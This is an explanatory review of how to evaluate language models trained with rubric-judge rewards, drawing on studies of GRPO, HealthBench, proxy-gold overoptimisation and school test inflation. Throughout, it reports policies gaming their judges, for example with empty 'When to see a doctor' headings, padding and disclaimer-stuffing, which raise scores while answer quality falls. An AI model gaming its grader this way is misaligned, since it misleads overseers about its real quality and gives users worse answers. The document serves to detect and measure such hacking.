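# Evaluating RL-trained agents with a rubric judge that was never the training reward

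## Background: rubric rewards, judges and held-out tests

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards is a way to train language models on tasks that have no answer key. The model in training (the policy) writes responses to a prompt, a second language model (the judge) grades them against a list of weighted criteria (the rubric), and the training algorithm makes the better-scored kinds of response more likely. Because the judge makes mistakes, a rising score can mean that the policy writes better responses or that it has learned to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. To tell which, researchers also grade the trained policy with a different judge or a separate benchmark that never supplied the reward.

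### Why rubrics

In mathematics and programming, a short program can usually compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Medical advice and explanations of a research field can't be checked this way. One common workaround is a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

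A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller, mostly yes-or-no questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the rise of the idea to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted "nearly-verifiable criteria" for prompts without verifiable answers. One rubric in the book, for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts, requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which is easy to check, and a well-organised, coherent response, which leaves much to the judge's discretion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that vague criteria like the second are common in large training sets because it is hard to write specific, checkable ones for every prompt, and that the same generic wording then recurs across prompts.

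A precursor to this approach is Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed list of principles to all prompts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the newer rubrics as the same kind of list, but specific to a single prompt.

### One training step

The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt; Gunjal et al. and Yang et al. both used 16. The judge reads each response alongside the rubric and marks every criterion met or unmet, and a formula turns the marks into one number, the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards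 less probable.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward in a form that allows for negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Weights are positive for things a response should do and negative for things it should avoid. A response earns the weight of a negative criterion by not doing what the criterion describes, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

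In a hypothetical example, a parent asks whether antibiotics will help a child's cold, the rubric has four criteria, and the policy writes four responses.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | met | met | unmet | unmet |
| Lists the warning signs that call for a doctor | +5 | met | unmet | met | unmet |
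| Is well organised | +3 | met | met | met | unmet |
| Recommends antibiotics left over from an earlier illness | −5 | unmet | unmet | met | unmet |
| **Reward** | | 20/20 = 1.00 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

The absolute weights add up to 20. Response B earns 7 and 3 for what it does and 5 for avoiding the old antibiotics, so it scores 15/20, or 0.75. Response D scores 0.25 for doing no harm, the same as a blank response would. The group's average is 0.60 and its standard deviation is about 0.29, so GRPO assigns advantages of roughly +1.4 to A, +0.5 to B, −0.7 to C and −1.2 to D.

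Now suppose response B ends with "see a doctor if you are worried" and the judge accepts this as a list of warning signs. B's reward rises to 1.00, the same as A's. The calculation doesn't distinguish A's real list from B's closing line, which names no warning signs, so the update reinforces both equally.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI published an early and much-copied form of this recipe in 2025. They assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives the most weight to including the correct dosing formula and recommending about 150 mEq, and less to explaining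 why doctors correct the imbalance only partly at first.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, chosen because it is cheap. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, one pass through the medical prompts requires about 2.4 million verdicts. Yang and colleagues trained with the same judge and used a stronger one, which they say costs twenty times as much, only for periodic checks.

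Gunjal and colleagues tried the weighted formula and a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The looser version did best overall. It beat a policy trained on the judge's rating, without any rubric, by up to 31% in relative terms on the medical benchmark HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, but GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied the training reward, also graded the HealthBench responses.

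### HealthBench and its official judge

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the standard example of a rubric-based benchmark. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and *Medmarks* (2026) counts 48,562 distinct criteria in their rubrics. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote two of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*: the +7 criterion about antibiotics in the table above, and one worth −8 for a response that recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, HealthBench Hard, is often used as a separate test. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *HealthBench-Psych* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report HealthBench results in the documents that accompany their models.

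The benchmark specifies OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its judge, which assesses each criterion in a separate call. It also specifies a scoring rule that differs from the reward formula above. The points for all criteria met, including penalties, are added up and divided by the sum of the positive points alone. A single conversation can therefore score below zero, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains; only the average over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Under this rule, response C in the example gets (5 + 3 − 5)/15 = 0.20, compared with 0.40 under the reward formula, and the blank page gets 0.

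Within a single prompt, this hardly matters for training. The two rules differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which GRPO's subtraction and division remove, so the policy receives the same training signal from either. It matters a good deal for reported scores, because scores from the two rules are not comparable. An evaluation score depends on the tasks, the rubric, the judge, the judge's prompt and the aggregation rule together.

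Agnoli and colleagues compared the official judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians on a random sample of 3,000 examples that the physicians had also graded. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another, scoring 0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, an agreement measure that gives "met" and "unmet" verdicts equal weight. This result makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable stand-in for one physician on responses like those in the sample. It is much weaker evidence about responses from a policy trained against GPT-4.1, since training may have steered the policy towards responses that GPT-4.1 grades wrongly.

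### Three meanings of "held out"

In most of machine learning, "held out" describes examples that were not used in training. When a judge supplies the reward, the term is ambiguous because it can refer to either the tasks or the judge.

Some evaluations use new tasks but keep the judge that supplied the training reward. The HealthBench result in *Rubrics as Rewards* is one example, and the main test in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) is another. *Rubrics as Privileged Information* trains on 2,000 HealthBench prompts with GPT-4.1 as the source of the reward, then tests on 2,500 other HealthBench prompts under the official protocol, whose judge is also GPT-4.1. A benchmark's official judge is not held out if it also supplied the training reward. Such a test still shows that the policy has not merely memorised good answers to its training prompts.

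A held-out test scored by the training judge cannot show whether the policy has learned to exploit that judge's errors. Yang and colleagues describe a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the content. In the antibiotics example, the policy might similarly learn to begin with bullets under the heading "When to see a doctor", and the training judge would mark the warning-signs criterion as met without much regard to what the bullets contain. Suppose an evaluator then poses 500 new questions on topics such as back pain and migraine. The judge makes the same error on these, so the score rises about as much as it did in training. The evaluator sees no gap between old and new tasks and concludes that the improvement generalises. The higher score does generalise, but only because the same trick works on the new tasks.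 A judge that checked the content of the bullets would not give the mark. In real training runs, Yang and colleagues saw this pattern on benchmarks outside the training data, where the training judge's score kept rising after a stronger judge's score had begun to fall.

An evaluator can keep the responses and rubrics and change only the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models from different companies regrade the responses that the training judge had scored, using the same criteria and aggregation formula. The prompts came from a test split, so the policy had not trained on them, but they were the same kind as the training prompts and their rubrics came from the same source. Any gap between the two scores therefore comes from the judges. But both judges use the same rubric, so if it has no criterion against padding, neither will deduct points for a long, repetitive answer.

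The most demanding held-out test replaces the tasks, criteria and grader all at once. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 363 office-type tasks and held out 40 from the same collection. They treat those 40 only as a check that the training pipeline works, because the held-out tasks share tool formats, task templates and grading quirks with the training tasks. Their graders were fixed programs, so this problem is not limited to language-model judges. Success on the 40 tasks rose from 10% to 27.5% (from 4 tasks to 11). On five outside benchmarks with their own tasks and graders, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, and there was only one full training run, so the smaller gains do not show how much of the larger one came from quirks. Scores still rose on all five,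 including two on software engineering, which the training tasks did not cover. This is decent evidence that something useful carried over.

The five held-out tests differ in how separate they are from training. Toolathlon inspired the training collection and shares some of its tool software, and results on Toolathlon influenced the choice of base model.

### Leakage

Leakage weakens each of these tests. It occurs when information about the test reaches training, the choice among trained models, or the agent during the test itself. The term comes from predictive modelling. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Because the relationship is absent from the world about which the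 researchers make their claim, the measured performance is usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan's literature survey found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. Leakage can also occur without passing through the reward. If an evaluator saves ten versions of a policy and publishes the one that a second judge scored highest, that judge's scores have influenced the selection even though they were never used in training. Mehta and colleagues guarded against this by keeping outside benchmark scores out of the reward, the training settings, the choice of the final version and the decision when to stop.

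## Why a measure that never served as the reward is stronger evidence

The case for a held-out judge is mostly arithmetic. Any judge's score contains the judge's mistakes as well as the quality of the response, and Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a sum. In slightly simpler notation,

$$J = q + b + \varepsilon$$

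Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, $b$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Bias is points the judge reliably gives for something other than quality, for example when it always accepts the heading "When to see a doctor" as a list of warning signs. Noise makes the judge accept an answer on one reading and reject the same answer on the next.

The training algorithm receives only the judge's score, which combines quality, bias and noise, so it reinforces bias as readily as quality. Noise mostly cancels over thousands of steps because it contains nothing consistent for the policy to learn, but a bias raises the score for the same behaviour every time. The policy must produce that behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, and in two of eight settings the policy never learned to exploit the planted bias, which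 they attribute to how rarely it produced the rewarded behaviour.

A held-out judge has biases of its own, and some of them may overlap with the training judge's. Let $s$ be the share of the exploited bias that also earns points from the held-out judge. Averaged over many responses, the changes from before training to after it are

$$\Delta J_{\text{train}} = \Delta q + \Delta b \qquad\qquad \Delta J_{\text{held-out}} = \Delta q + s\,\Delta b + \Delta u$$

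where $u$ is the rest of the held-out judge's bias. Training had no reason to push $u$ in either direction, so the example below sets $\Delta u$ to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose the training reward rises by 20 points on a 100-point scale, with 5 points from better answers and 15 from exploiting the reward's bias. A held-out judge that shares none of that bias shows a gain of 5. A judge that shares 60% of it adds 9 points for the exploited bias and shows a gain of 14. An evaluator who compares the 14-point gain with the 20-point gain will probably conclude that most of the improvement is real, when only a quarter of it is.

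Every row of this table produces the same two readings, +20 from the training judge and +14 from the held-out judge, so you can't tell from the +14 which row applies.

| Share of the exploited bias that the held-out judge has too | Change in true quality | Exploited bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | +14 | +6 |
| 50% | +8 | +12 |
| 60% | +5 | +15 |
| 70% | 0 | +20 |
| 80% | −10 | +30 |

In the bottom row the answers have become much worse, and both scores still rise.

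Unless the held-out judge penalises the trick, the two readings still limit the gain in quality to at most 14 points and the exploited bias to at least 6. A wide proxy–gold gap is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but a narrow gap could reflect either a real improvement or a weakness that both judges share. If the held-out score falls while the reward climbs, true quality has fallen too. These limits don't hold if the held-out judge penalises the trick, because its score then understates the real gain. If it deducted 3 points, for example, a real gain of 5 would appear as +2.

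All of this assumes that the two judges use the same units. A constant difference in strictness disappears when the evaluator subtracts the score before training from the score after, but a difference in scale remains. If the held-out judge gives 7 points for an improvement that earns 10 from the training judge, a completely real gain of 20 points on the training judge also shows up as 14 on the held-out judge.

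Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for cases in which the bias term rises while true quality stays flat or falls. The worked example wouldn't qualify because true quality also rises, even though three-quarters of the gain is illusory.

### Proxy and gold reward models

The two-judge design took its standard form in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before rubric rewards were common. They wanted to measure how far one can optimise against a learned reward model before the results get worse by the standard that the model imitates. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which compared pairs of responses and marked the better one. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised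 a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score without optimising for it.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite, with no training at all. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimised policy and the original one assign to responses. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to a divergence of about 5.9 and the best of 60,000 to about 10. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

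$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how quickly further optimisation eats into them. Both depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for instance, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 responses, and choosing from a larger pool would make the chosen answer worse on average. Under the reinforcement learning formula the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. (This formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.)

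The proxy score kept climbing, roughly in proportion to $d$. Anyone who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress, even as the gold score peaked and then fell. The curves were also predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

Some of this decline in value needs no systematic bias at all. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting high-scoring responses partly selects lucky ones, and the expected gold gain is only a fraction of the proxy gain:

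$$\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\text{proxy gain}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

With noise three times as variable as quality, the fraction is one quarter, the same 5 in 20 as in the worked example. But noise of this kind only slows the rise in the gold score, so it can't explain why the score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing the policy towards responses unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

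For the same judge, the share of added reward that comes from better quality rather than exploited bias can therefore change during training. It may be most of the added reward early in a run and none of it late in the run, so a good held-out result from halfway through training is weak evidence about the final policy.

Gao and colleagues tried the common remedy of penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. At a given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so an evaluator who saw only the training reward would have counted it as an improvement. They add that this may depend on their settings. They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold in both. This result is little evidence about today's policies, because they tested only two sizes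 and warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The gold score again rose and then fell. They also trained five proxies on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores. This eliminated the decline with best-of-n sampling, even at 12,500 responses. With PPO, eliminating the decline also required a small KL penalty. These results directly support the idea that much of the exploited error is specific to one scorer, since even near-copies of the proxy didn't share it. Using the lowest score would not have caught any error that all five proxies had in common.

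None of these experiments tests the hard case, where $s$ is not zero. The gold model is correct by definition and every proxy error is a departure from it, so $s$ is zero by construction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up might not carry over to real scorers, because reward models may be substantially correlated. The set-up also does not cover the gap between what raters mark as better and what people want.

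### What the 2026 revision changes

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data produced better proxies, but no tidy rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the largest achievable gold gain grows roughly as

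$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The reasoning treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy's gain is then capped by the lower of two limits. First, a policy whose initial choices don't depend on reward, and which can move only $K$ from its starting point, can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its reward signal. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give the proxy no information about any others. At best, the proxy identifies the best of those responses, for a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$, or less if only some of them suit the prompt.

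The distance a policy can usefully travel grows very slowly with the amount of information about preferences that went into its reward. Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which justifies twice the divergence and yields a gain about 40% larger. Beyond that distance, the proxy score can keep rising, but the comparisons can't produce any further gain.

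Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, but the tests on larger proxies with clean labels favoured the square root. The results suggest that returns to data diminish very sharply, though the exact shape is less certain.

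This extends the 2022 result more than it overturns it, and the tests are narrower. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted responses from a fixed policy without training one, and they used no human preferences. For rubric rewards the rule is at most a qualitative guide, because a language model that grades from a prompt and a rubric has no obvious $M$ for the formula.

### The older precedent in schools

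Education researchers had met the same problem long before. In Texas in the 1990s, students had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate, and its results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) compared TAAS scores with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students and carries no rewards or penalties for them or their schools.

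Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about as much as they did nationally, so more than half of the gain on the state test didn't appear on NAEP. The gap between black and white students shrank substantially on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP. In fourth-grade maths, NAEP also showed a large gain, well above the national one but smaller than the gain on the state test, so the improvement was real but the state test overstated it.

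Klein and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but they thought narrow preparation was plausible because the state published the questions after each round and the next year's looked much the same. They also quote the testing expert Robert Linn's caution that a divergence doesn't prove NAEP right and the state test wrong. It does cast doubt on whether the gains extend beyond the state's own test. Students may not try hard on NAEP, since nothing depends on the result, but Klein and colleagues argue that any such effect should be fairly constant from year to year, so it would lower the scores without distorting the trend. By the same reasoning, it is better to compare a held-out judge's scores before and after training than to take either score at face value.

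An earlier study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), comes closer to a controlled experiment. It examined a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test ("Test C") with another ("Test B") after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to third-graders in 36 schools. The typical school scored about four academic months lower in maths than it had in 1986, when the test still counted. Roughly 750 students took both tests in 1990, and the median student scored seven months lower in maths on Test C than on Test B.

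Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Another sample of students took a second version of Test B, which also didn't count, and scored within a month of their official results. The schools' minority enrolment also hadn't changed enough on average to account for the drop. The reading results were less clear. Schools' reading scores on the old test had also dropped by about four months, but students who took both tests in 1990 had the same median grade level on each.

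More recently, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) find that state test trends run about 0.05 standard deviations above NAEP trends over each two-year period, which over four years is well below the discrepancy in Texas reading scores. They put the underlying correlation between the two sets of trends at about 0.61 since 2015. So a measure that people are working to raise can stay informative even when it overstates their progress. It is doubtful that rubric judges stay as informative, because a school gets its results once a year, whereas a policy in training may get millions of verdicts and has far more opportunity to learn what the judge will accept.

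### The held-out judge makes mistakes too

The school district example suggests that a held-out judge can be a useful check even though it is another fallible language model, and sometimes a worse one. Test C was no better than Test B. It had been the district's high-stakes test until 1986, and its questions did not change afterwards. It became useful as a check because teachers had stopped preparing students for it.

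A less accurate judge can give a more accurate estimate of improvement, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that neither judge ever rejects a criterion that a response meets. Before training, the training judge wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria, and the held-out judge wrongly accepts 20%. During training, the policy learns phrasings that fool the training judge, and that judge's rate of wrong acceptance rises to 50%. The held-out judge makes different mistakes, so its rate stays at 20%. The policy's actual improvement is small, from meeting 50% of the criteria to meeting 55%.

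| | Before training | After training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria really met | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Training judge's score | 55% | 77.5% | +22.5 |
| Held-out judge's score | 60% | 64% | +4 |

The held-out judge started with twice the training judge's error rate, but the training judge became the less accurate of the two after the policy trained against it. The held-out judge's errors stayed about the same, so its scores before and after training are 9 or 10 points too high, and its estimate of the change is off by one point.

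The held-out judge still has to respond to real differences in quality. A judge that tossed a coin for every criterion would share no bias with any other judge, but it would show no change whether or not the policy had improved. A noisy judge needs more responses to detect real differences. The held-out judge's remaining bias, the $\Delta u$ that the worked example set to zero, can also drift by accident. For example, if training makes answers more formal for good reasons and the held-out judge gives formal answers higher scores, its score will rise a little too far. Such accidental drift can go either way, whereas training pushes the training judge's errors consistently upwards.

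### When the argument fails

It fails, first, when the two judges share a weakness. Language models learn from similar text and often from one another's output, so both judges may well have a bias toward length or confident phrasing. Wang and colleagues found that some of their policies that had learned to exploit a planted bias lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares pairs of answers. They suspect that this model favors the same habits. Using a different judge therefore doesn't guarantee that $s$ is small. Checking this requires evidence beyond the judges' scores, such as careful human grades on a sample of the same responses.

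The argument also fails once developers use the held-out score to make decisions. Adding the held-out judge to the reward may well produce a better policy, as the lowest-of-five rule did for Coste and colleagues, but the evaluator then needs a new held-out judge. Choosing among saved versions of a policy by their held-out scores is a less obvious problem, because it inflates the winner's score. If ten versions are equally good, and the judge's average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With a hundred versions, it will look about 2.5 points better. Aouad and colleagues made this kind of choice when they reported peak gains at the number of responses with the highest gold score. That suits a study of the best achievable result, but a developer who chose a policy this way would need fresh evidence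 of how good it is.

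## What experiments find when a second judge grades the trained model

In an ordinary training run, nobody can observe true quality and judge bias separately. But researchers can count the criteria that the training judge marks as met and stronger judges mark as unmet. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for four runs that differed only in subject and training judge.

### A weak training judge and a strong one

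The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for five passes through about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. The held-out panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from the policy before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were wrong acceptances. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were wrong acceptances and 4.4% were wrong rejections.

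With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose steeply and kept rising in the second half of the run, while the panel's score rose much less and had levelled off by then. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and ended at 0.36. Training with the weak judge therefore did improve the policy by the panel's measure, but by less than the training reward suggested.

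To measure the problem at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps they look at the criteria that the training judge accepts now but rejected at the previous checkpoint, and ask how many of these new credits all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

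A criterion counts as exploited only if the training judge newly accepts it and every panel judge rejects it. If the training judge newly accepts three criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one worth 5, the exploitation rate is 5/15, or 33%.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
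| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The level of this rate is harder to interpret than its trend. The policy writes a fresh response at every checkpoint, so some criteria count as new credits only because the judge happened to make a mistake on this response and not on the last one. An error-prone judge will therefore have a high rate from the start, as GPT-4o-mini did in science. The rise in the rate is better evidence that training was steering the policy towards the judge's mistakes. But the rate could also rise because real improvements run out, so that errors make up a larger share of the remaining new credits.

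Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored these policies higher overall, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The panel used the same kind of rubric as the training judge, so an outside check was useful. Every 50 steps, both medical policies answered 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but their listed scores give about 19%. Some of the drop is probably chance, since the peak is the best of ten checkpoints, but all five later scores are lower, and the last is the lowest of the five. The policy trained with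 GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316, keeping almost all of its gain.

Each combination of subject and judge had only one training run. The contrast between the two judges is large and appears in both subjects, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates could well differ in another run.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations for each case and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories.

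In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them, such as one that gave a recommendation without the required comparison. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied, or accepted a claim without the required reason. In the remaining 29%, the response mentioned the right topic or a related idea but never made the specific claim. Accepting "see a doctor if you are worried" as a list of warning signs would be an error of this kind.

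GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies seem to have produced more of the same near-misses as training went on, not new kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric grading. If so, a held-out judge probably has them too in a milder form, and shares some of the exploited bias with the training judge. The evidence for this is a little weak, because one model wrote all the diagnoses and was told to leave out every detail of the content, which could make quite different mistakes look alike.

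### A diagnostic from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Then they calculate how probable each response is under the same policy with the rubric in view and without it:

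$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.10 means that a typical token is about 10% less probable when the policy isn't given the rubric. The gap shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

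Having the rubric in view greatly changes what the policy writes. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 with the rubric in view, about twice the best score that training under GPT-4o-mini achieved without the rubric. This gives the diagnostic a good and fairly stable target.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint every time, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. The practical benefit of using the gap instead was modest. Across the three sizes of medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, stopping where the training reward peaked would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of panel score, compared with at most 0.13 for stopping where the gap was smallest.

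The diagnostic measures how close the policy has come to answers written for the rubric, so it can't detect flaws in the rubric itself. In the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but by then graders without the rubric preferred the initial model to the trained one.

### Graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge run, whose HealthBench curve looked healthy, with the base model on 500 medical prompts. The three panel judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when they graded without it. In the grading without the rubric, the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

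| Rating without the rubric | Base model | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better judge can't fix this, because the graders with the rubric were the best judges in the study. The more likely cause is the rubrics' criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the response to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not all the ways an answer might be bloated, off-topic or subtly false.

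The policy changed much as this weighting would suggest. After training, it satisfied 42.5% of the "include" criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers contained more errors because they made more claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same prompt, they found that satisfying more "include" criteria correlated with more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but not with a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01).

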